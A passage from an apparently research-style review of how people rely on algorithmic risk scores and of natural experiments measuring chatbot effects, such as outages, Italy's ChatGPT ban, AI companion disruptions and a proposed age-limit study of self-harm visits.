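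Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct and concluded that this kind of public scrutiny doesn't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. But a modest benefit would have been hard to detect, because the tool recommended detention for only a fifth of defendants. If judges had detained an extra 10% of that fifth, and a third of those people would otherwise have missed court or been arrested, misconduct would have fallen by only 0.7 percentage points.

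Court staff describe the same fear openly. One officer recommends against bail for people accused of rape, whatever the tool recommends, and told Riley, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". Another agency prints a disclaimer on every report stating that the recommendation is automatic and not the opinion of its staff. Judges told Esthappan that they mention the score when it supports a decision that might anger a victim or the public. When it doesn't support their decision, they say they decided "despite" the score and give their own reasons.

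The same motive can therefore lead people to follow a tool in one case and override it in another. An agency whose override rate stayed level might conclude that nothing had changed, even if staff had begun to follow all the harsh recommendations and override more of the lenient ones.

### Vivid cases and distrust

Fear of blame is easy to confuse with overreaction to a shocking case, because both make people stricter. One way to distinguish them is to check whether the person could be blamed for the case. The less skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic court became stricter after a defendant was arrested for a violent crime, even though in most cases another judge had released that defendant. This looks more like overreaction than self-protection, though a judge might also see such a case as a warning that they could be blamed for a similar one.

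If people override a tool because they think it is unreliable, we would expect them to do so in many kinds of cases, and more often after seeing it make mistakes. Laboratory experiments have found that people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still predicts better than a human.

Most field evidence on distrust is self-reported. Several judges told Esthappan that scores could exaggerate the risk posed by people with old convictions or no job. One of them still found very high and very low scores useful. Some officers trust the tool more than their own judgement, and one told Riley that nobody should ever override it.

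Doubting a score doesn't always stop people from following it. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with their tool, but 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with it. If both figures come from the same judges, at least 16% regularly decide in line with a tool they don't regularly agree with.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

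A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study what people do when a tool is wrong. From August 2016, staff on the county's child-abuse hotline saw a score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. The score combined predictions, based on government records, of whether someone would report the child again and whether the county would later remove the child from home. If the removal score was 18 or higher, the screen showed a flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

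The fault made some database queries return zero when they should have found a record. As a result, the displayed score matched the correct one in only 22% of cases, though most errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared 12,680 reports from before the tool with 10,946 from its first 17 months.

Staff responded to the tool. The share of calls they investigated rose from 65% to 77% among calls that should have had a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. Investigation rates at each score had been stable before the tool arrived, so a gradual trend probably doesn't explain the change.

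| | Screen showed a flag | Screen showed no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the flags that should have appeared were missing, yet staff investigated the calls with missing flags about as often as the calls with a flag. More generally, when the displayed score was too low, the odds that staff would investigate were about 1.7 times as high as for similar calls with the same correct score, displayed without error. Those investigations were also more likely to end with the county offering services to the family or reopening an old case, which suggests that staff had good reason to investigate.

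But the fault did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero can lower a family's score only if the family has a record, so families whose scores were too low may have had more serious histories than others with the same correct score. Staff may have been reacting to those histories without noticing that the score was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still conclude, from how those investigations ended, that staff corrected the tool's errors when scores were too low. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that staff did not follow the score blindly, because a worker who relied only on the displayed score would have investigated these calls less often, not more.

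The 41 flags that appeared by mistake are the best evidence of people following the tool too closely. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for calls with these flags as for similar calls without a flag, and the investigations were less likely to lead to any help for the family. Neither result met the study's standard for statistical significance because there were so few calls.

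Staff discretion also affected the racial gap in investigations. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated 68% of calls involving Black children and 59% of other calls. Afterwards they investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap stayed at nine percentage points. If the county had investigated only the calls with the highest displayed scores, the gap would have been 15 points.

*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) is more favourable to the same tool. It uses difference-in-differences and finds that the tool reduced racial disparities in decisions to investigate, open a case and remove a child from home. Fogliato and colleagues compared the county only with its own past, so they could have missed an improvement if disparities would otherwise have grown. Both studies suggest that giving staff the tool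 did not widen racial disparities.

### Too much reliance or too little?

Over-reliance is following a recommendation despite good reason to reject it, and under-reliance is overriding one that would have led to a better decision. Most of the court evidence points to under-reliance. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by four. Whether those overrides were mistakes depends on how the defendants would have behaved if released, but Anwar and colleagues' results suggest that judges elsewhere could release many more people with little or no increase in crime.

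Over-reliance occurs in courts. Fogliato and colleagues describe research on miscalculated sentencing guidelines in Maryland, which found that judges gave shorter sentences for violent offences when the recommendation was mistakenly too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. People may therefore be good at catching one kind of error but poor at catching the other, and an overall override rate would hide this difference.

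Immigration officers, by contrast, almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Several features of the job could explain why some people follow a tool so much more closely than others, but the evidence for each is thin:

| Feature | Evidence that it makes people follow the tool | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors check overrides | Hotline staff investigated more of the wrongly flagged calls; supervisors at the immigration agency can overrule officers | There were only 41 such calls, and immigration officers may have favoured detention anyway |
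| Little time for each case | A judge told Esthappan that scores help most in a rush | Bail judges often override tools in hearings of a few minutes |
| The tool recommends the cautious option | Judges followed detention advice more closely before elections | Over the whole period, the judges in that study released two-thirds of the people whom the tool recommended detaining |

Supervision seems the most plausible of the three explanations because it directly changes how hard it is to override a recommendation. A Kentucky judge only had to give a brief reason, while an Allegheny worker had to persuade a supervisor. But hotline staff investigated high-risk calls just as often when the flag was missing and they needed no approval. This suggests that the approval rule wasn't the main reason they followed the tool, unless the calls with missing flags were more serious.

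Explanations for why hotline staff avoided so many of the tool's errors are also conjecture. Fogliato and colleagues point out that staff heard the call themselves and could look up the family's correct records. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, so newer staff might be worse at noticing when a score doesn't fit the case. The screen gave no reasons for the score. Showing reasons might have exposed the fault, or it might have led staff not to check the records.

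An agency could test some of these ideas cheaply. For example, it could require a supervisor's approval in some offices before others and compare how often staff in each group of offices follow recommendations later found to rest on wrong data. To measure the effect of experience, it could compare staff hired just before and just after the tool arrived, though the earlier group would also have spent slightly longer in the job.

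## Natural experiments on chatbots and other general-purpose AI

Chatbots are harder to study with natural experiments than the scores used in Allegheny County. A hotline worker there saw one score before making one decision, and the county recorded what happened to the family. A chatbot user may ask for computer code and for advice about a divorce on the same day. No cutoff divides chatbot users into two groups, and no agency records how their lives turn out.

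Natural experiments therefore have to rely on changes in access. A chatbot may go down for a few hours, a government or a website may ban it, or the company that runs it may alter or withdraw it. Sometimes a new AI feature affects some topics but not others. Researchers usually estimate an intention-to-treat effect, because they can tell who was able to use the AI but not who did. The seven studies below measure outcomes using public data, such as code, forum posts and financial trades. None of them uses medical records, police reports, or data on fraud losses or security breaches, and most measure something other than harm.

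### Outages and new trading programs

Users can't choose when a service fails, which makes outages a promising source of variation. Wu (2026) built a registry of outages, the AI Incident and Disruption Archive (*AIDA*), which lists 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. The providers include OpenAI, Anthropic and nine Chinese model developers, along with cloud and software services. Wu started with 8,189 reports and merged those that described the same failure. Moonshot, for instance, had posted 35 hourly notices about a single outage of its Kimi model. At the 17 companies in the registry that develop their own models, 709 incidents interrupted services for programmers for one hour to one day.

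Wu then used the registry to study automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Traders write programs that, for example, exploit price gaps between exchanges. The blockchain records the release of each new program and every trade it makes. Researchers can therefore check separately whether outages stop people from releasing programs and whether they stop existing programs from trading.

The main analysis counts how many addresses (trading accounts) released a new trading program each day. It relates that number to the hours of disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic on the same day and on each of the three days before, adjusting for the month and the day of the week. In this model, each hour of disruption on the same day multiplies the expected number by about 0.95, so eight hours reduce it to about 67% of normal.

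| Days since an eight-hour outage | Addresses releasing a new trading program (normal = 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Wu suggests that an outage delays programs awaiting final tests, which lowers releases that day, and programs at an earlier stage, which lowers releases two days later. The backlog would then clear on day three. This is plausible, but the rise on day three could be chance. The accounts released only 2,892 trading programs in 768 days, or fewer than four a day, so a fall of a third means roughly one fewer release.

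Programs that were already running kept trading. During outages at any of the model developers, the number of trades exploiting price gaps was 0.99 times its normal level (interval 0.96 to 1.02). This makes sense because a program has to react within milliseconds to win these trades, and a chatbot takes several seconds to answer.

A general internet failure probably doesn't explain the fall in new programs. On outage days, about as many of the same traders as usual released software of any kind, most of it unrelated to trading. Adjusting for failures at cloud companies also barely changed the estimate. Overload caused about a fifth of the outages with a known cause, so services may tend to fail on unusually busy days. But traders would probably release more programs on those days, which would make the fall look smaller than it was.

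The evidence from Base, a cheaper blockchain, is weaker. The number of traders releasing a program there fell to 88% of normal two days after an eight-hour outage. But when Wu included all the model developers, the hourly count of new programs did not change during outages.

Liquidations on Ethereum, in which a program repays part of someone's risky loan and takes the collateral at a discount, did fall during outages, to about a quarter of their normal rate in the main sample. Wu does not explain the drop. It could mean that some running programs rely on AI after all. But liquidations come in bursts when prices move, so a few bursts can dominate the average, and the drop did not clearly begin and end with the outages.

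### Dependence is not harm

The missing programs are good evidence that these traders depended on AI to write software in 2025 and 2026, but they don't show that AI made anyone worse off. Many of the programs may have arrived a few days late.

Whether fewer trading programs would be bad also depends on what the programs do. Some exploit price gaps, which brings prices on different exchanges closer together. Others carry out "sandwich attacks", in which they spot someone's pending order, buy just before it and sell just after it, at that person's expense. Wu's count of new programs includes both kinds. A study of harm would need to measure a different outcome, such as how much money the victims of sandwich attacks lost on days with and without AI.

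The longer trend shows little sign that AI has drawn people into sandwich attacks. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, the number of addresses used to exploit price gaps rose from 914 to 3,749, while the number used for sandwich attacks fell from 207 to 133. Sandwich attacks require fast access to other people's orders, which a coding assistant can't supply.

Outages can also lead researchers to underestimate a tool's effect. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. The agents kept up their faster pace when the assistant went down, apparently because they had learned from it. Comparing their pace during outages with their pace just before would therefore wrongly suggest that the assistant had not helped them.

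Outages can also lead researchers to overestimate a tool's effect if people have organised their work around it. Suppose a programmer finished ten projects a year before AI and finishes twelve with it, but works at a rate of only six a year when it is down. Comparing the programmer's output during outages with their usual output would make it look as if AI had doubled it, when AI had raised it by a fifth.

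### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Bans last longer than outages, so people have more time to adapt to them and to get round them. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) uses difference-in-differences to compare software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal. The data cover 88,022 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code and work on it together.

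During the ban, Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% relative to the others. Output is the number of times they started a project, saved changes to code or proposed changes to a shared project. The fall was 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. Italian developers also became 8.4% less likely to take up new programming languages, though that result is significant only at the 10% level.

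According to the abstract, access to ChatGPT also increased knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. That figure compares the four weeks after the ban with the eight weeks before it. Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of access. Knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban itself.

Like the effect of access at Alibaba, the 6.4% understates the effect on people who used the tool, because some developers had never used ChatGPT and others could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Suppose that 40% of Italian developers had been using ChatGPT, that a fifth of those used a VPN during the ban, and that losing access cut a user's output by 20%. Then 32% of developers lost access, and the measured effect is 0.32 × 20%, or 6.4%.

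Nobody knows the real shares, and Bonabi and colleagues did not measure VPN use. They argue that few people would have set up a VPN in the first week of the ban, and they find similar effects when they look at that week alone. This is only mildly reassuring, because setting up a VPN takes minutes and the people who relied on ChatGPT most had the most reason to do it immediately.

An earlier study of the same ban, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, reached a different conclusion. It compared the four days before the ban with the four days after, and found no significant overall change in how much Italian developers produced, and an improvement among the less experienced ones. Bonabi and colleagues reply that such a short window misses effects that take time to build up. But in their week-by-week estimates, output fell most in the first week, by about 8%, and was almost back to normal in the third.

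The size of the fall also depends on the comparison period, because Italian developers were relatively busy in early February, two months before the ban. Comparing the average of the weekly estimates during the ban with the average for only the four weeks before it gives a fall of about 4% instead of 6.4%. The two studies suggest that losing ChatGPT lowered output a little, but the effect on beginners remains uncertain.

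A fall in output during a ban suggests that ChatGPT had a benefit. Counting contributions doesn't measure the quality of the code, and a study of harm might count security flaws instead. The result also concerns the ChatGPT of early 2023, which could suggest code but, unlike current models, couldn't carry out long programming tasks by itself.

### Websites that banned AI-written answers

By April 2023, 18 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had banned posts written by AI, though members could still consult ChatGPT in private. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of these communities with 85 similar ones that had no ban.

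After a ban, members posted about 13% more questions. The number of answers per question did not change significantly, but satisfactory answers came more slowly. The share of questions for which the asker accepted an answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the average share of about 16%.

Both changes occurred only in communities outside science and technology, such as those about culture and the arts. Ma and colleagues argue that people in these communities value human replies, so a ban makes the site more attractive to them. The researchers attribute the slower answers partly to people no longer having AI's help to write them.

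The loss of AI-written text is unlikely to explain the whole delay. Detection software flagged 3.6% of the answers in the sample as AI-written, and the bans reduced that share without eliminating it. The loss of AI text could explain the whole delay only if AI had written about a fifth of all the quickly accepted answers. That could be true if AI answers were unusually fast, or if the software missed most of them. But people also had more questions to answer, and Ma and colleagues found that members wrote longer and more careful posts after the bans, which take more time.

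Slow replies are a problem for the people waiting for them. But communities introduced the bans partly because they feared that AI answers were unreliable. These outcomes can't show whether the bans protected anyone from bad advice, because an asker can quickly accept a wrong answer.

### When a company changes an AI companion

Some people use chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and the companies that run these chatbots can change them overnight. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and some users protested that they had lost a friend. Later that year Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats.

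*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven ended a service or removed a character or model. The rest changed the companion or limited what users could do with it.

Nineteen of the disruptions had enough discussion on Reddit to analyse. The data consist of 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the affected platforms, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. Software classified each one by whether its language suggested anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. Do and colleagues then measured the jump in each kind of language when the disruption began. They allowed for the earlier trend and for changes over the same days in three other forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

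| Language in posts and comments | Change in odds when the disruption began | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The interval for that outcome includes zero, but Do and colleagues still count it as an increase because their test only limits how often they get the direction of an effect wrong. On average, they found no clear jump in depression or loneliness.

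Disruptions that cut off a way of relating to the companion were more strongly associated with distress than those that only made it worse or less convenient to use. The change in the odds of suicidal language was about 46% larger, with an interval from 10% to 91%. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to save old conversations. But these comparisons rely on only 19 events to separate the effects of four features, so a few unusual cases could account for the results. The disruptions that did most to break relationships were also followed by grief language that was more positive, which is hard to reconcile with the other findings.

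The choice of events probably exaggerates the average effect, because it leaves out changes that nobody minded. Do and colleagues included a disruption only if users had lost the companion altogether or if news reports or other records showed that users had reacted badly.

Posts on a forum can also show more distress because distressed members post more often, even if no member has become more distressed. Suppose 1,000 people use an AI companion, 100 of them are anxious, and on a normal day 20 anxious people and 180 others post. After the company changes the companion, 40 anxious people post to complain, along with the usual 180 others. The anxious share of posters rises from 10% to 18%, though the number of anxious people hasn't changed. Following the same people over time would avoid this problem, and medical records or calls to crisis lines would measure harm better than the wording of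 posts.

Even so, this study comes closer than the others to measuring a health harm. The harm, if real, comes from losing a companion, so the study doesn't show whether having one is good or bad for people. Someone might be upset to lose either a source of comfort or a source of unhealthy dependence. Half of the 30 disruptions were responses to safety concerns, regulation or other outside rules, and 14 days is too short to find out whether users were eventually better off.

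### People who choose a companion

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when people start using an AI companion. The study identified Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and compared each user's posts from the year before their first post in a Replika forum with those from the year after. After matching, it had 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither.

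The share of posts with suicidal language rose by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups. The share with language suggesting loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points more, and signs of depression also increased. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater interest in relationships.

No outside event determined who got a companion or when, although Yuan and colleagues call this a quasi-experiment. People may turn to Replika because their lives have just got worse. In one of the 18 interviews that accompany the analysis, a person described modelling an AI girlfriend on a partner who had died. After a bereavement, someone might both download a companion and write more about loneliness, even if the companion helped. Matching people on what they wrote during the previous year can't correct for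 a loss too recent to appear in that writing.

Two features of the data could also inflate the results. The later posts include those in the Replika forums, where people are likely to write about loneliness. Yuan and colleagues also identified users from posts written between January 2023 and February 2025, a period that includes Replika's removal of erotic role-play, so some of the distress in the year after people joined may come from the disruption that Do and colleagues studied rather than from using the companion. The association is worrying enough to justify better studies, but it is weak evidence that companions cause suicidal thoughts.

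### Google's AI summaries and Reddit

When everyone gets an AI feature at about the same time, researchers can use an area the feature doesn't reach as a comparison. Google's AI Overviews place an AI-written summary, with links to its sources, above the ordinary search results. The summaries can cite most Reddit communities, but Google doesn't let them cite communities for adult content, which still appear in the ordinary results. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, compared 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones, before and after Google extended the feature to six more countries on 15 August 2024.

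| | Comments per day before | Comments per day after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |

The difference between the two changes is 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0% of the general communities' starting level. The number of people commenting rose by a similar proportion, so the growth seems to come from new participants, not from regulars writing more.

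More than a quarter of that effect comes from the decline in adult communities, which the summaries can't cite. If something else drove people away from adult communities without affecting the rest of Reddit, the true effect would be nearer 9%. The two groups also started at very different levels, so the size of the effect depends on how we measure change. In proportional terms, general communities grew by 9% while adult ones shrank by 11%, which makes the effect about 22%. The summaries had also been available to Americans since May 2024, so the "before" period includes three months of partial exposure, which would make the estimate too low.

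Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to sort the communities by whether people could get most of the value from the posts alone or needed the discussion. The gain was 17.6 comments a day in the discussion-based communities and 7.7 in the others. They argue that a summary can state a fact but can't replace a conversation about what living in Paris is like, so people who see the summary go to Reddit to read one. Google later introduced AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions. After it became available worldwide in August 2025, the extra gain in comments for discussion-based communities disappeared.

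More comments are good for Reddit's business, but they don't show whether readers got better information. Other websites may have lost visitors. Zhang and colleagues cite Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate that AI Overviews cut visits to Wikipedia pages by about 15%. They also cite a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary links to outside sites by 38%. Such losses harm publishers that depend on visitors for revenue.

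### Did people stop asking each other for help?

ChatGPT is more useful to someone with a tax question than to someone who wants to show off their knitting. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, therefore compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities. They counted posts in the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and in the same calendar months a year earlier, to avoid seasonal differences.

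Posts asking for advice rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. This contradicts Gao and Hahn's finding that posts in Reddit advice communities fell by about 8%. It has less bearing on the falls of 14% and 25% that other researchers found on Stack Overflow, a separate site for programmers.

The number of posts could stay steady even if people asked fewer questions, if AI wrote the replacements. Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI-detection software on 274,411 posts, comparing 2021–22 with 2024–25. The share written by AI rose by two to three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. That difference would have had to be 5.1 points to hide a fall as large as the one Gao and Hahn reported.

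Ibrahim and Zaki checked their method by repeating the whole comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT did not exist and the true effect had to be zero. This check is the most useful part of the study for other researchers. Different types of community often diverged anyway, by as much as the effects that other studies had attributed to ChatGPT. For example, communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as what a strange object is, had already been shrinking by about 18% a year before the launch. The 18% fall in their posts afterward is therefore not strong evidence by itself that people were asking ChatGPT instead.

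It might be a social loss if people ask one another fewer questions, but this study gives no sign that this had happened on Reddit by May 2023, when far fewer people used AI than do now. The study's check would also be a good test of the Google result. General and adult communities moved in parallel for the seven months before August 2024, but drift can take a year or more to show up. Repeating the comparison at dates before AI Overviews existed would show how often the two groups drift 12% apart on their own.

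## Designing a credible study of harm from frontier AI

Researchers can use an age limit to measure harm with medical records instead of forum posts. In late 2025, the companion app Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. If those chats were leading some teenagers to hurt themselves, emergency visits for self-harm should have fallen among people just under 18 relative to people just over 18. Researchers could use the same design to study frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) wherever a developer or a law sets an age limit.

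### The rule and its dates

Character.AI announced the restriction on 29 October 2025. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, planned to lower that limit over the following weeks, and promised to end their open-ended chats by 25 November. It also introduced age checks. According to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*, the company began removing the chats in the United States on 24 November, then did the same in other countries.

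Teenagers could still use the rest of the app, including Stories, where users steer an illustrated plot by choosing from set options. The treatment is therefore the loss of open-ended chat only. The California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) describes the restriction as covering people "18 years and younger", but the company's rule covers only those under 18. A researcher who followed the department's wording would wrongly count 18-year-olds as restricted.

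For four weeks after the announcement, teenagers had partial access and knew that it was ending. The study should leave those weeks out.

### Comparing visits on either side of 18

Suppose hospitals record the following rates of emergency visits for self-harm per 100,000 people per month. Both periods run from December to May because visits may follow the school calendar.

| Invented figures | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
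|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 17 | 50.0 | 52.0 | +2.0 |
| Aged 18 | 46.0 | 48.5 | +2.5 |

Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 2.0 − 2.5, or −0.5 visits per 100,000 people per month. A researcher with exact birth dates could instead measure the jump in visits at the 18th birthday in each period and subtract the earlier jump from the later one, as Albright did with Kentucky's bail recommendations.

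That second method has a weakness here, because people age past the limit. Someone who was a month short of 18 when the restriction began lost the chats for only a month. Turning 18 restores access, but it doesn't undo any effects of the months without it, and a teenager who has found other things to do may never go back. The jump at 18 could be close to zero even if losing access had a large effect.

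The first method has a milder form of the same problem. By May 2026, about half of 18-year-olds had spent some time under the restriction before turning 18. Sorting people by date of birth helps because anyone born before 25 November 2007 was already 18 when the chats ended, while people born later lost access until they turned 18.

### What else could change the number of visits

Turning 18 can also change which hospital treats someone, who consents to the treatment and whether they still live with their parents. The subtraction removes these long-standing differences, but not new ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that by August 2026, OpenAI was giving every user it could identify as under 18 a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language. The study should stop before then. It also needs a record of new state laws, since Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should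 (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety.

California's health department promoted mental health services for young people as the restriction took effect. The campaign could have prevented some visits or prompted some families to seek care. The services covered both children and young adults, so the effects on 17- and 18-year-olds may largely cancel out. Repeating the analysis without California would be a simple check.

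**False ages.** Users entered their own date of birth and could easily lie about it, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. The study should therefore use the age on the hospital record, which a teenager has little reason to falsify. But some 17-year-olds will have kept their access by lying or getting past the age check, and the most attached users had the strongest reason to try. If those users were also at greatest risk, the restriction could have had little effect even if the chats were harmful.

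**Switching.** A teenager who loses access to one companion chatbot can switch to another, so the study would measure the effect of losing Character.AI while its rivals remain available. That is the right effect for judging the company's decision, but it could badly understate the harm from companion chatbots as a group. As with the German petrol stations, the effect may depend on whether competitors do the same.

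The restriction on 17-year-olds may also affect 18-year-olds, because they often sit in the same classroom. Suppose it cuts visits by 1% among 17-year-olds, who then spend more time with their 18-year-old friends, and those friends' visits fall by 0.4% as a result. The comparison would show a fall of only 0.6%. Using 20-year-olds for comparison would reduce this problem, but they differ more from 17-year-olds in other ways.

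The restriction could also have done harm. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a young user, since cut off for being a minor, who wrote, "The app helped me manage my mental health". A lawyer for families suing the company told Nolan that it had not addressed the psychological impact of cutting young users off suddenly. Visits might rise in the first month and fall later, so the average effect over six months could be zero. Researchers should commit in advance to estimating the effect in each period separately.

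### How many people the study needs

In an invented example, suppose there are 50 visits per 100,000 person-months (one person-month is one person followed for one month), 5% of people use the product, and losing it cuts users' visits by 20%. The rate among users falls by 10 per 100,000 person-months, but the other 95% of people don't use the product, so the rate in the whole population falls by only 0.5 per 100,000.

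Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. To compare two equal groups, they need roughly:

person-months per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × rate ÷ difference²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The rate is 50 per 100,000, or 0.0005.

| Data | Difference to detect | Person-months needed per group |
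|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.5 per 100,000 | About 314 million |
| Known users only | 10 per 100,000 | About 784,000 |

If 5% of people use the product, a study of the whole population needs 400 times as much data as a study of users alone. Including non-users multiplies the difference by *u*, the share of people who use the product. The data required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so it grows by a factor of 1 ÷ *u*². For a product that 1% of people use, that factor would be 10,000.

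This assumes that users and non-users start with the same rate of visits. If users' rate were twice the population's, a 20% fall would be easier to see in either dataset, and the ratio would be 200.

About four million Americans are 17 at any time, which gives 48 million person-months a year. Even complete national hospital records would take more than six years to supply 314 million person-months. The before-and-after design needs twice as much data per group, because it compares four groups instead of two and each adds random variation. Each group would need about 627 million person-months for the whole population, or 1.6 million for known users.

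The real share of teenagers affected is uncertain. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to state attorneys general, Character.AI holds data on more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. If all of those minors were active users aged 13 to 17, they would make up about 10% of that age group, and the population study would need a quarter as much data. But some accounts are probably dormant, and the 2.1 million excludes minors who claimed to be adults.

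Evasion and switching further increase the amount of data the study needs. If 30% of the 17-year-old users keep their access, the effect on the population shrinks from 1% to 0.7%, and the study needs about twice as much data. If half of those who lose access also move to an equally harmful rival, the effect shrinks to 0.35%, and the study needs about eight times the original amount.

More data would not fix a biased comparison. Over 314 million person-months, a 1% effect is about 1,600 fewer visits out of 157,000. A small change in how hospitals record self-harm at one age could easily produce a difference that large. Among known users, the expected fall is 20%, which such a small change could not explain.

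### Finding the users

The better study therefore starts with a list of people who used Character.AI before the announcement. Anyone who joined later, or lied about their age to stay, did so in response to the restriction. A health agency could match the list to hospital records and see each person's true age. It could also check that visits had barely changed among 17-year-olds who never used the app. To reach 1.6 million person-months per group, the study would need to follow about 260,000 people in each for six months.

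That list may soon be harder to obtain. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and reminded users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that they could export their data or delete their accounts. On 2 December, it named a buyer for the platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) and said the buyer would not receive any under-18 accounts or associated data. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December.

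Everyone who was 17 when the restriction began has since turned 18, so the accounts that matter most for this design may survive the sale, though data on younger teenagers may not. Protecting those teenagers is a good reason to keep their data from a buyer, and 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale over children's privacy. A public agency that had already matched the accounts to health records could have kept the few facts a study needs without keeping any chats.

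### When users choose the moment

People choose when to talk to a chatbot about self-harm, and they probably do so because a crisis has already begun. Hospital visits would therefore be more common in the few days after these conversations even if the chatbot's replies had no effect. A researcher who used chat logs to find the conversations and counted the visits that followed could not separate the effect of the replies from that of the crisis.

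*Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (Iannelli, 2026) measured this problem for a more ordinary outcome, web searches. The data came from a commercial panel whose members had agreed to have their browsing, Google searches and use of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude recorded. In the half hour after an AI answer, people made about 2.9 more searches per hour than at ordinary moments. A simple study would attribute those extra searches to the answer.

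Iannelli then chose moments when the same person had been browsing about as actively, at a similar time of day, but had received no AI answer. Searches were also higher after these "inert timestamps", by about 2.1 per hour, even though there was no answer to cause the increase. That increase was 76% of the apparent effect, with a 95% interval from 64% to 88%. Someone planning a trip opens hotel pages, asks a chatbot about neighbourhoods and runs more searches, and would have run many of those searches without asking the chatbot.

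Iannelli tried the usual remedy, comparing people who got an answer with others who had been similarly active over the previous 30 days, but inert timestamps still reproduced 75% of the increase. Two people can be similarly active over a month when only one of them is busy at the minute the answer arrives. Comparing the half hour after an answer with the half hour before it was no better. People had been searching even more before the answer, so this comparison would suggest that AI answers cut searching by about half.

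Comparing each answer with moments that followed similar recent activity reduced the estimated increase to about 0.8 searches per hour. Some of that may still be bias, because a person can decide to search before anything appears in the logs. Iannelli simulated cases where the true effect was zero but this comparison was biased, and found that placebo checks of a normal size could not reliably detect the bias.

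The 76% applies only to answers that followed periods of browsing, which were 4.5% of all answers. After quiet periods, inert timestamps reproduced none of the increase. The figure for self-harm could be higher or lower, but the same problem would arise because distress can prompt both the conversation and the hospital visit. The age-limit design avoids this problem because Character.AI, rather than its users, chose the date of the restriction.

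### Silent updates and simultaneous releases

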